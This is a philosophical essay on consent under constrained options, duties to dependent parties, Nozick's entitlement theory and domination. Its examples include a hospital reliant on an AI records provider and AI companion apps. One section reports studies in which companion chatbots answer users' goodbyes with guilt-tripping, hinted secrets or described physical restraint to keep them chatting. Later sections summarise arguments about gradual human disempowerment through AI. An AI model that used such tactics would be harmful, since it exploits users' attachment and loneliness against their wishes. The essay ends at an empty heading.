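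Mel still wants the counter back. She agrees because she would otherwise get no benefits, and she first persuades the city to delete her statements after a month. She has bargained well in a bad position, and her preferences haven't adapted to it. Any doubt about her consent therefore concerns whether it is voluntary. Enoch thinks such a choice is her own, but that she consents only to taking this option over the others she has. Her consent doesn't show that the city was right to leave her with those options.

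*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with a secure income. The paper argues that such forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences, although writers who follow Khader's classification tend to call them that. The paper's view seems right, because the mother may understand her situation better than anyone who wants to correct her, and she needs food rather than different preferences.

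Tariq's case is the hardest of the three, and an objection to Enoch bears on it. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) describes a gay man in a violently homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat the oppression by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and in time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Oppression produced his new preference for working with others, but it would be strange to say that the preference isn't his own.

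Pettigrew has since argued, on the Blog of the APA, that the effect of social pressure on consent depends on how the pressure works. He imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one because their partner and society punish people who don't. Holt pays careful attention to the child while looking after it, and discovers that games that once seemed dull bring them closer. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective. The pressure forced Holt to be a parent but left Holt free to decide what being a parent was worth. Someone who learned to want nothing for herself because her family punished her whenever she wanted something had much less freedom to decide what she valued.

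By this standard, Tariq's consent is sound if he used the system and found it good, but more doubtful if he talked himself out of missing the clerks because missing them was unpleasant. An outsider could hardly tell which had happened, and Tariq might not know either.

### The charge of paternalism

If officials may discount what people say because hardship has shaped it, they can overrule the people least able to resist them. John Stuart Mill saw this danger. In *On Liberty* (1859) he condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed stopping it by force because, he argued, the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill treated their agreement as settling the question, when he should have asked what had shaped it.

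Enoch nevertheless gives several reasons for restraint. A defect in someone's consent removes one reason against interfering with her, but it isn't a reason to interfere. Officials can't easily distinguish a woman whose preferences have adapted from one who is choosing shrewdly among bad options, and banning the choice may take away her best option. She also has an interest, which Enoch calls sovereignty, in having the last word about her own life, even when injustice shaped her preferences. He still accepts what he calls a "dangerous conclusion", that one of the main reasons for leaving people alone is weaker or even absent in these cases.

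Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) criticises theories of this general kind on which nobody can be autonomous under oppressive social conditions. She argues that if only autonomous people have a claim against paternalism, oppressed people lose that claim because others have oppressed them. Enoch can answer that oppressed people keep their sovereignty, but his answer is incomplete because he leaves open how much weight sovereignty has.

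Even a plainly unjust history doesn't always justify discounting a preference. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. As an adult she loves the game, so stopping her in order to undo her parents' wrong would only harm her again.

The city could reopen the counter without overriding anyone's preferences. Joan and Tariq could go on using the system, and Mel could go back to the clerks. Much of the danger comes from assuming that an adapted preference has to be overridden. The objection is much stronger against a city that banned the system because it thought Tariq had deceived himself. But adding options costs money, and officials who have to justify the expense will want to know how many people would use them.

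### Asking before or after

Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 claimants, and the city surveys them before and after it closes the counter. The figures below are invented.

| Claimants | Number | Preferred the system before | Willing to use it after | Prefer it to a clerk after | Would use it if the counter reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always liked the system | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
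| Tried it and found it better | 150 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turned against the clerks once they had gone | 200 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Still want the clerks | 350 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Total for the system** | **1,000** | **300** | **1,000** | **650** | **450** |

If the city asks after the closure whether people are willing to use the system, everyone says yes, because the alternative is no benefits. Asking whether they would rather have a clerk is better because it identifies people like Mel, but it still counts the 200 who have adapted as supporters. The city could truthfully report that support had risen from 30% to 65%, though more than half of the rise came from removing the clerks. Reopening the counter would reveal most of this effect, except among people who had permanently lost their old preference or had forgotten how to fill in the forms themselves.

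Pettigrew gives a real example of this sequence. A lesbian woman in Britain in 2012 might have preferred to stay unmarried because the law did not yet let her marry the person she loved. She could have told a survey that year that she was quite content, but that would have been a terrible reason to keep the law.

Counting only the preferences people had before their options narrowed would stop the city from using the closure to create support for it. But it would also ignore the 150 claimants who discovered that the system was better, and it would rely on what Holt thought about children before having one. Counting only later preferences respects the people who now have to live with the result, but it rewards the city for closing the counter.

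Another approach combines a person's wishes from different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers AI systems that would do this and then encourage the behaviour they estimate the person would ultimately want. The problem is how much weight to give each period. If every year counted equally, a claimant who missed the clerks for one year and then liked the system for nine would count as favouring it by nine to one, so a supplier would look better the faster its customers adapted.

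It seems better to ask how the preference changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, in which people change their own preferences by seeking knowledge or experience, with manipulation, in which someone else changes them without permission. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls people's wishes about how their preferences change "preference-change preferences", and argues that people have strong reason to want processes that are not manipulative and serve their own goals. These wishes are useful evidence, but they can adapt too. Pettigrew notes that someone may first come to prefer what his community allows, then come to prefer being a person who prefers it, and so on at each higher level.

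Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's account may be circular, using the example of a system designed to produce the preferences it then satisfies. Whether the system is unjust depends partly on whether it gives people what they want, and whether their wants should count depends on whether the system is unjust. Enoch can avoid the circle when there is a separate injustice, such as a broken promise or an unlawful closure. This reply isn't available when everybody followed the rules and the only question is whether people's satisfaction is genuine. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds designers responsible for the interactions through which preferences form as well as for the outcomes, but this doesn't settle which preferences they should encourage.

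When to ask people also depends on what the answer is for. If the city wants to read Tariq's bank statements tomorrow, it should ask him now and normally accept his answer, unless somebody has wronged or deceived him. If the city wants to know whether closing the counter was justified, his present answer is poor evidence, because the closure helped to produce it.

The city could have avoided much of the difficulty by running the system alongside the counter for a year and then asking people which they preferred. The 150 claimants would have had time to find out that they liked the system, and the 200 would have had no reason to turn against the clerks. In the survey, 450 people would have preferred the system and 550 the counter. The city might still have decided that the clerks cost too much, but it could not have claimed that most people were glad to lose them.

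## What is owed to those who depend on you

The city could have kept its benefits counter open for another year, and the provider could have warned the hospital about the price before the hospital dismissed its staff. Neither had promised this, but some philosophers think both may have owed it anyway, because others depended on them.

### Goodin's principle

We owe more to our families, friends and clients than to strangers. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that parents owe a child so much because its welfare depends so heavily on what they do, and he explained duties to friends, patients, employees and business partners in the same way. He rejected the usual explanation, that we have taken these duties on, as a lawyer does by accepting a client. He thought duties often "just happen to you". A couple who never planned to have a child still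 have to feed it, and the child has made no agreement with anyone.

According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online exposition of Goodin's book, he held that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, our choices. People are always vulnerable to particular others in particular ways. A patient on the operating table, for example, is vulnerable to the surgeon but not to the surgeon's accountant. The principle doesn't mention promises, so it also covers strangers whom our choices can harm. Goodin used it to defend foreign aid, the welfare state and duties to future generations.

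He also thought we should prevent people from becoming exploitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that dependence is exploitable only if four conditions all hold. The relationship must be asymmetrical, the weaker party must need something, she must be unable to get it elsewhere, and the stronger party must have discretion over whether to supply it. All four hold when the hospital renews its contract, but not all four held when it signed the first one, because it still had its own staff.

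All four conditions are necessary, so removing any one of them is enough to prevent exploitation. Panitch and Horne explain in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need* that Goodin wanted the welfare state to remove discretion. An official who must pay everyone who meets the rules can't demand favours in return, whereas a private charity can turn people away arbitrarily. A fixed renewal price would limit the provider's discretion in the same way.

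### Too much, or on the wrong person

Nearly everyone is vulnerable to somebody, so the principle could require help for everyone with everything. Goodin replied that it is "first and foremost an argument for aiding those in dire need". This limit makes the principle more manageable, but less useful to a hospital that could find the 300 by postponing a new car park.

The principle may also burden whoever is nearest. Suppose an elderly woman has three children, one of whom lives next door. She depends mostly on that child, who therefore seems to owe her most of the care, while the other two can reduce their duties by moving further away. If a passenger on a plane stops breathing, it seems right that someone who knows how to resuscitate him should have the duty to help. It seems much less fair that one child should have to nurse her mother for ten years because she lives closest.

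Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, suggested that special duties are a way of dividing up duties that everyone has. On this view, all three children owe their mother care, and the one next door might do the visiting while the others pay for a nurse. If the arrangement breaks down, the duty returns to all of them. This answer works well where someone, such as a family or a government, can divide up the duties, but nobody has divided up responsibility for the hospital.

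Goodin also held that it doesn't matter how someone became dependent. Following the philosopher Eva Kittay, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) disagree in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*. They think how the dependence arose often affects both whether it is fair to hold someone responsible and what that person should do about it. They seem to be right, since a provider that talked the managers into dismissing their staff owes the hospital more than one that the managers approached after the dismissals. Goodin's main claim still holds, because a person can have duties to someone whose dependence he did nothing to cause.

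Panitch and Horne object instead that vulnerability is a "middle-man". To be vulnerable is only to be at risk of some harm. If a man is starving, his need for food and the harm of hunger already explain why someone should feed him. They direct this objection mainly at attempts to justify public health care, and they accept that vulnerability helps to explain what we owe to people who depend on us personally. That concession matters here because, while a prisoner's hunger explains why someone should feed him, his dependence on the prison explains why the prison should do it.

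Rogers and colleagues also worry that a principle about protecting people invites others to run their lives. They want protection to strengthen a person's ability to decide for herself wherever possible, and they distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability:

- *Inherent* vulnerability comes from being human. Everyone can fall ill, go hungry or need company.
- *Situational* vulnerability comes from someone's circumstances. A flood may make an insured family in a rich country homeless for weeks, and a family in a poor country homeless for good.
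- *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, oppression, or help that makes things worse. A disabled woman needs a carer, for example, and the carer abuses her.

Their example of help that makes things worse is the Australian government's 2007 emergency intervention in Aboriginal communities, which followed an official report on child sexual abuse. The hospital's dependence is situational, but it would also be partly pathogenic if the provider had designed its service to make leaving difficult.

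### Doctors and trustees

The law already imposes strict duties on some people because others have to rely on them. A fiduciary, such as a trustee who manages property for a child, must act loyally in another person's interests. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits.

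The child could not have had the new lease anyway, so the trustee could have argued, in line with the non-worseness claim, that he had made nobody worse off. The law rejects this defence because a trustee who may profit if a renewal fails has less reason to try hard to secure one for the child.

Doctors have similar duties, though how far the law treats them as fiduciaries varies from place to place. An American doctor may stop treating a patient, but she must normally give him enough notice to find another doctor. If she stops in the middle of treatment without that notice, he can sue her for abandonment.

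These examples only partly support Goodin. As his opponents would point out, trustees and doctors usually choose their roles. But they can't choose the duties that come with those roles, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty.

Ordinary suppliers are not fiduciaries, and the UK Supreme Court's decision against Times Travel shows how reluctant English judges are to protect one business from another's bargaining power. Fiduciaries may charge for their work, but courts tend to be more suspicious of a fee that a lawyer raises halfway through a case than of one she agreed with her client at the start, because a client can't easily replace her mid-case. The hospital is in a similar position at the renewal, even if the law doesn't treat it like the lawyer's client.

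### Companions that discourage leaving

Some people now depend on AI systems for company. AI companions such as Replika and Character.ai are chatbots that play the part of a friend, lover or therapist over months or years. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) reports that nearly 1 in 20 of 750 people surveyed in the UK said they relied on AI for emotional support.

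Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that firms that sell AI companions have a reason to make users more dependent. People use a companion to feel less lonely, but the firm earns more the longer they stay and the more attached they become. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They describe companions that agree with nearly everything, simulate feelings of their own, and send intimate voice messages that users must pay to hear. Such a product turns an ordinary need for company into what Rogers and colleagues call pathogenic vulnerability.

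The firm also controls the relationship completely. In early 2023 Luka, the maker of Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play from its characters. Some users were so distressed that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted suicide prevention information.

Muldoon and Parke offer a theory but don't measure how many users it fits. They accept that a firm's interests partly coincide with those of its users, since people also pay for things that do them good. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides better evidence about design by studying what companions do when a user says goodbye.

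Researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, the researchers classified 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes as manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to improve users' wellbeing, produced no such replies. The test can't show that anyone at the other firms intended the manipulation, but Flourish's results show that a companion app can operate without it.

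The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave as soon as it replied. The table shows what they did on average after each kind of reply.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| It needs the user and begs her to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
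| Surprise that she is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint that she hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| It grabs her arm and forbids her to go | 1.59 | 63 |
| It has one more thing to tell her | 3.60 | 98 |

People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

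The delays were short, and the participants had known the companion for only a quarter of an hour. The experiment therefore shows that curiosity, anger and politeness can keep people from leaving for a minute or so, but it provides little evidence about dependence. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to give up the app. That gives firms a reason not to use them, but the reason is weakest for the most attached users, because they are the least likely to leave.

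### What companions do for people

AI companions also help some people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also describes a voice assistant that showed promise in helping autistic teenagers manage their daily routines, and a tabletop robot that helps older people keep in touch with their families. But it reports a four-week experiment in which people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This was a correlation, and may partly reflect lonely people using chatbots more.

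What is owed to people who depend on an AI companion depends largely on what other help they can get. The Bennett School's article cites figures showing that 16,522 people in England had been waiting more than 18 months for mental health treatment. For these people, the alternative to a companion may be no help at all.

Knox and colleagues compare having a particular AI companion with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. They count the companion as harmful if the user is worse off than in at least one of those alternatives. A lonely man may therefore be better off with a manipulative companion than with none and still have a complaint against its maker, of the same kind as the hiker who paid $1,000 for water.

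### When the price rises or the service ends

Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a group of women in China who suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" closed abruptly in 2023. Knox and colleagues count a companion's vulnerability to closure as a harmful trait in itself. They note that some users also mourned when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a general chatbot model, from its main interface. They suggest that closure causes harms ranging from grief to the loss of therapeutic support, but most of these links are hypotheses that nobody has yet tested properly.

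The law gives users little protection. Knox and colleagues explain that an American who suffers only emotional harm must normally show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe harm and behaved intolerably. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires firms to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have procedures for preventing suicide, but it doesn't cover how they close a service. In January 2026, the parties to the best-known lawsuit, over the death of a teenager who used Character.ai, agreed in principle to settle before any final ruling on what the company owed him.

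What, then, should a provider do when it wants more money or wants to stop?

One answer is that the provider owes nothing beyond the contract. Extra duties cost money, so providers would charge everyone more or turn away the customers most likely to become dependent. Some customers can also protect themselves by asking for a longer contract, as the hospital's managers could have done, but it would be unreasonable to expect that of a grieving man who downloaded an app.

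Notice is usually the cheapest protection to add. Suppose a year's warning would let the hospital rebuild its department gradually, for an extra 80 instead of 200. Refusing the renewal would then cost it 180 in all, so the managers would not agree to pay 200 to renew. Notice therefore protects the hospital's bargaining position as well as its patients.

A provider can also help its customers move elsewhere, for example by giving the hospital its records in a form that other suppliers can read. This is harder with an AI companion. A user can take his old conversations to another firm, but even with access to them, the new companion may seem like a stranger to him.

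If neither of these is enough, the provider should continue the service for a while. A hospital that needs a year to rebuild and gets a month's notice has a good claim to the other eleven months. The old price of 40 a year would be reasonable then, since it is twice what the service costs to run. But the claim has to end eventually, or any firm that served dependent people would have to serve them forever. A bankrupt firm can't continue at all, which is why Knox and colleagues recommend that makers of companions publish a closure plan at launch. The plan might include insurance to keep the system running, or a commitment to release the code or hand the service to someone else.

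Knox and colleagues also worry about companions that never end. Some Replika users feel guilty about deleting a character or leaving it idle. The researchers point to certain Tamagotchis, virtual pets that grew up, found a partner and moved out if their owners looked after them well. A firm that has to close a companion could similarly use the notice period to prepare users for the end and encourage them to spend time with people.

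How much a firm owes its users should depend partly on how far it encouraged their dependence. Muldoon and Parke reproduce Replika advertisements and argue that Luka aimed its marketing at lonely men and people with childhood trauma. A firm that seeks out such customers should expect them to come to rely on it, and it owes them more than a spreadsheet maker would owe a user who unexpectedly became attached to the program.

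Suppose a widower pays $10 a month for an AI companion that costs the firm $5 to run. After two years, when he talks to it every evening, the firm raises the price to $60. He pays because losing it would feel like a second bereavement. Unlike the hospital, he has no department to rebuild, and no rival can sell him the same companion. He gets nothing new for the extra $50, so the firm is charging him for his attachment to the companion.

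It would be worse if the companion itself asked him for the money, or begged him not to let it die when he tried to cancel. The firm would then be using his affection against him, which a duty of loyalty like a trustee's would forbid. Figueroa argues on similar grounds for a ban on undisclosed advertising in conversations with companions, because a user who thinks he is confiding in a friend doesn't expect a sales pitch. Even a firm too poor to offer a year's notice could obey both rules.

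## Whether fair steps lead to a fair result

A defender of the provider could point out that the hospital chose the first contract, its managers chose to dismiss the staff, and the provider broke no promise. If every step was fair, it may seem that the result must be fair too. Nozick made the best-known argument of this kind.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarters

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick lets his readers start from whichever distribution of property they think just, such as a perfectly equal one. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. The fans happily drop their quarters into a box with his name on it. A million people come in one season, so he earns 1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000, which is more than anyone else has. The argument runs:

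1. The first distribution is just, so everyone is entitled to what they hold.
2. The fans voluntarily give Chamberlain some of what they are entitled to.
3. Voluntary transfers that start from a just distribution always lead to another just distribution.
4. So the new distribution is just, however unequal it is.

Nozick compared the third premise with logic, where valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. He insisted that the steps must really have happened. A thief can't keep his loot just because his victims could have given it to him.

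He was arguing against any theory that requires property to follow a pattern, such as equality or reward according to merit. To preserve the pattern, a government would have to stop the fans from paying Chamberlain or keep taking the money back. A socialist society, he wrote, would have to "forbid capitalist acts between consenting adults".

Suppose everyone starts with $10,000. After one season, each fan has $9,999.75 and Chamberlain has $260,000, 26 times as much. Ten such seasons cost each fan $2.50 and bring Chamberlain $2.5 million. It is hard to object to a fan spending $2.50 on basketball, but $2.5 million can buy things that affect people who don't care about the game.

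### What the fans agreed to

Nozick accepted that the first premise is false in the real world, where people have acquired property by theft, fraud and enslavement. He thought justice requires correcting such wrongs but did not work out how. The argument therefore doesn't justify any existing fortune, but anyone who wants a just society to stay equal still has to answer it.

The second premise is easy to accept about the fans, who could have spent their quarters on sweets or the cinema. But the argument also has to cover later transfers. Suppose Chamberlain buys every flat in a small town and doubles the rents, and the tenants pay because they have nowhere else to live. On Nozick's account of the worker with one job left, they pay voluntarily as long as everyone has acted within their rights, but on Olsaretti's they don't, because they have no acceptable alternative.

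The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) makes the related point that the strength of freedom-based defences of markets depends on whether only the state's coercive rules limit freedom, or whether obstacles created by many anonymous decisions do too. Cohen opened *Justice, freedom, and market transactions* by setting Nozick's third premise beside Hale's claim that the law coerces people whenever it protects property. If Hale is right, the transaction includes the police who would evict the tenants.

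In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, a chapter of *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen objects mainly to the third premise. One reason to limit how much a person may own, however he acquired it, is that great wealth can give him unacceptable power over others. A fan who pays a quarter to watch a game has not agreed to give Chamberlain that power. Nozick also assumed that a fan willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play is willing for him to receive it, but a fan who values equality might prefer that the money went to a common fund.

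One could repair the premise by requiring that the fans would still have paid if they had known what their payments would lead to. But that doesn't address people who never went to a game. Nozick said their shares are unchanged, but Cohen replied that what someone can do with her share depends on what others have. A woman with $10,000 can rent a flat when her neighbours have the same, but perhaps not when one man owns all the flats.

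Nozick considered this possibility in a footnote, where he asked what we should say if the two parties to a transfer had separately used their money in the same way. The fans might each have put a quarter into housing, and rents might have risen anyway. That is a fair answer to someone who complains only about rising prices. But a million small investors would have found it much harder to act as a single landlord, and the transfers made a single landlord possible. Nozick also said he could not understand how envy of Chamberlain could ground a claim of justice, but the tenants are complaining about their rent, not about Chamberlain being richer than they are.

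Nozick thought it unrealistic to expect people to keep things equal by choosing not to upset the pattern. Everyone would have to want to keep the pattern above all else, know which of their actions would disturb it, and coordinate with strangers to avoid those actions. He seems right about this and about the constant interference that strict equality would need. But Cohen's worry supports a much looser rule. A tax only on very large fortunes would leave the fans free to pay Chamberlain and leave him rich, while making it harder for him to buy the town.

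### The only water hole

Nozick held that ownership begins when someone takes a thing that nobody owns, but he limited this with a condition adapted from John Locke, now known as the Lockean proviso. The taker gains no permanent right to the thing if taking it leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it, unless the taker compensates them. The proviso doesn't cover other kinds of loss, such as a baker's loss of customers to a new bakery.

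A person may therefore not claim the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same limit applies if there were several water holes and all but one dried up, even though the drought was not the remaining owner's fault. Nozick thought it would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep his from drying up. The limit is part of the owner's property right from the start, and does not come from a separate right of travellers to water that overrides his.

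A medical researcher who makes a cure from chemicals that anyone can buy may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because sick people have lost nothing they would have had without him. Nozick added that someone else could buy the researcher's entire supply without breaching the proviso. Nozick therefore allows a person to buy up all of a manufactured drug but not all the drinking water, although the customers may be equally desperate.

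He did allow such rights to weaken over time. Someone else would probably have made the same invention eventually, so he suggested limiting patents to roughly the time that would have taken. By the same reasoning, the provider's claim to set its own terms might weaken over time, since another firm would probably have built a similar system.

To apply the proviso, we need a baseline that people must not fall below. Nozick's was so low, compared with how much a society with private property produces, that he expected breaches only in catastrophes. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) objects that he must be imagining a state of nature without property, and that the correct comparison is with the status quo. But a status quo baseline would protect people who already profit from an injustice. Nozick's baseline gives the hospital almost no protection, because paying almost any price for keeping records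 would still leave it better off than a hospital in a world without property.

In one of Nozick's cases, a buyer makes secret bids to all the owners of a scarce substance at the same moment. Each owner sells, thinking she can easily buy more from the others, and the buyer ends up with the whole supply. He held that the original acquisition and the later transfers together breach the proviso. This is consistent with his third premise, because he builds the proviso into the rules for just transfers, but it means that nobody can tell whether a sale is just from that sale alone.

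### How a village loses its shop

The secret bidder at least intended the result. Often nobody does, as in this invented example.

A village of 500 households has one shop. The shop earns $10 a week from each household that does its main shopping there and costs $3,000 a week to run, so it needs 300 such households to break even. A supermarket in the city then starts a delivery service that would save each household $4 a week. Having the shop nearby is worth $9 a week to every household, including those that use it only for a forgotten pint of milk.

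The first 200 households can switch to the supermarket without any effect on the shop. When the 201st switches, the shop closes. The other 299 then order from the supermarket too, because they have nowhere else to shop.

| What the village does | Saving on groceries | Value of the shop | Levy | Weekly benefit per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shops in the village | $0 | $9 | $0 | $9 |
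| Everyone switches and the shop closes | $4 | $0 | $0 | $4 |
| Everyone switches and pays to keep the shop open | $4 | $9 | $6 | $7 |

The closure leaves every household $5 a week worse off than if nobody had switched, yet none of them made a foolish choice. A household that thinks its own departure has a one in 500 chance of closing the shop risks, on average, less than 2 cents a week of its own benefit to save $4. Its departure would also cost its neighbours about $6.60 on average, even after subtracting what the last 299 households save on deliveries, but few shoppers calculate that.

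The households that switched agreed to buy groceries from the supermarket, but nobody asked them whether the shop should close. They also had no authority to agree to this for their neighbours, so their agreements, however many, don't amount to consent from the 299 households that stayed with the shop. A household's decision to switch doesn't mean it was content to lose the shop either, because staying would almost certainly not have kept the shop open.

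A defender of the supermarket can answer that the villagers had no right to a shop, so nobody needed their permission to let it close. This seems correct, and the supermarket has probably wronged nobody. But the customers' consent then explains only why the supermarket may keep their money. It is no reason to oppose a levy that would keep the shop open. Nozick would object that a compulsory levy interferes with people who don't want the shop, and a household that never used it would have a fair complaint. However, his own point about the difficulty of coordinating with strangers also applies here, because all 500 households would rather keep the shop but can't do it by shopping separately.

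The hospital could lose its fallback in the same way. Suppose 50 hospitals dismiss their records staff, and the local college closes its course for records clerks because so few students apply. Rebuilding a department might then cost each hospital 450 instead of 300. No single hospital would have caused this, and even a hospital that never bought the AI system would find it harder to replace a retiring clerk.

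### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that people could lose most of their influence without any AI system seizing power. Firms would replace workers with AI because it did the work better or more cheaply. AI would produce more and more of the culture people consume, and governments would rely on it to write and carry out laws.

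Each replacement of people with AI might benefit whoever made it. But economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people's work and support. As that dependence disappeared, much of the pressure to look after people would disappear too, and people who had lost economic influence would find it harder to defend their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

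*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes a build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate that could erode humanity's ability to choose and reach its goals. As in the village, the people making these decisions agree to something much smaller than the result. Customers who accept a bank's AI adviser because it is quick are not agreeing that governments should need their citizens less.

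*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, compares such governments with oil states, which have less reason to look after their citizens because most of their income comes from oil rather than from citizens' labour. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, since Norway also has a lot of oil and treats its citizens well. This may be because Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil. If so, its example supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on workers.

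*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most direct objection. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other capital and receive the income from them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. A small number of owners and officials would then probably hold most of the power, rather than everyone losing it. These are rough notes, and their guess is that if developers solved the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But someone who lives on her wages and owns no capital would lose her influence in either case, and her position would be like that of the tenants in Chamberlain's town.

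According to the same notes, handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, and a slow process would leave time to respond. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigibility, roughly an AI's openness to human correction, would solve the problem. Defenders of the original argument reply that loyal AI systems don't remove problems of collective action. If each of the 500 households had a shopping assistant that did exactly what the household wanted, the assistants would still recommend the supermarket. But they might also warn the households about the shop and help them organise a levy. The disagreement is largely about whether people will find it easier to act together when they all have better advice.

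Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and fight over it. The expectation of powerful AI might by itself cause political upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect that people would stop it, since Jedlička also lists lock-in and people's attachment to AI among the forces that will shape what happens.

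The process could begin while people still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with people working with AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If these human-AI teams outperform people working without AI but express values those people would not, important work could drift away from human values even though a person signs off on all of it.

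How serious this is depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI is not enough to meet that definition. The village has lost its shop, but it could open another if the households agreed to pay for one. The hospital can still rebuild its department as long as there are clerks to hire.

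## Power over others without interference

Suppose the provider had renewed the hospital's contract at the old price of 40. The managers would have had no complaint about the price, but only because the provider chose not to ask for more. It could have asked for 200, and it could still do so next year. Some philosophers call being at someone's mercy in this way domination, and they think it is bad however well the stronger party behaves.

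### The kindly master

The usual example is a slave whose master never interferes with him. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, this slave seems to be free, which the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks is absurd. He defends an older idea of freedom, in which a free person has no master, not even a kind one. He calls this idea republican because he traces it to the Roman republic.

In *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, Mantzavinos and Pettit (2021) discuss Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law of the time gives her husband Torvald great power over her, but he dotes on her and denies her almost nothing. He forbids her macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, because she would lose this latitude if Torvald's goodwill ended.

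Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that interfering means removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her in her choice of what to say even if he lets her say what she likes, because she speaks with his permission.

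Pettit thinks domination is most clearly objectionable when it extends to a person's basic liberties, such as choosing whom to associate with and where to live. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He also assumes that dominating an organisation matters only because of its effect on individuals, so the hospital's complaint would belong to its patients and staff.

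It is less clear that a supplier who stops supplying interferes with anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Tom O'Shea worries that republicans overlook this kind of power in medicine, where a patient may be at the mercy of someone who can fail to help. A definition that left out this kind of power would miss most of the provider's power over the hospital.

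The political theorist Frank Lovett gives dependence a larger part. In his 2010 account, one party dominates another only if the weaker one would find it costly to leave. At a price of 40, leaving would have cost the hospital 60 a year during the first contract and would cost it 260 at the renewal. These sums are also the most that the provider could add to the price before the managers would do better to leave, so the hospital's dependence has more than quadrupled even if the price never changes. (Lovett also used to require that one side be more powerful. He dropped this because two evenly matched gunslingers can each kill the other at will.)

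Vrousalis defines exploitation as enriching oneself by dominating someone, which avoids the difficult task of working out a fair price. But this definition seems to imply that even a provider charging a modest 60 exploits the hospital if it has unchecked power over it. It is probably better to treat an unfair price and unchecked power as separate complaints, since the provider could fix either one without fixing the other.

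### Agreeing to have a master

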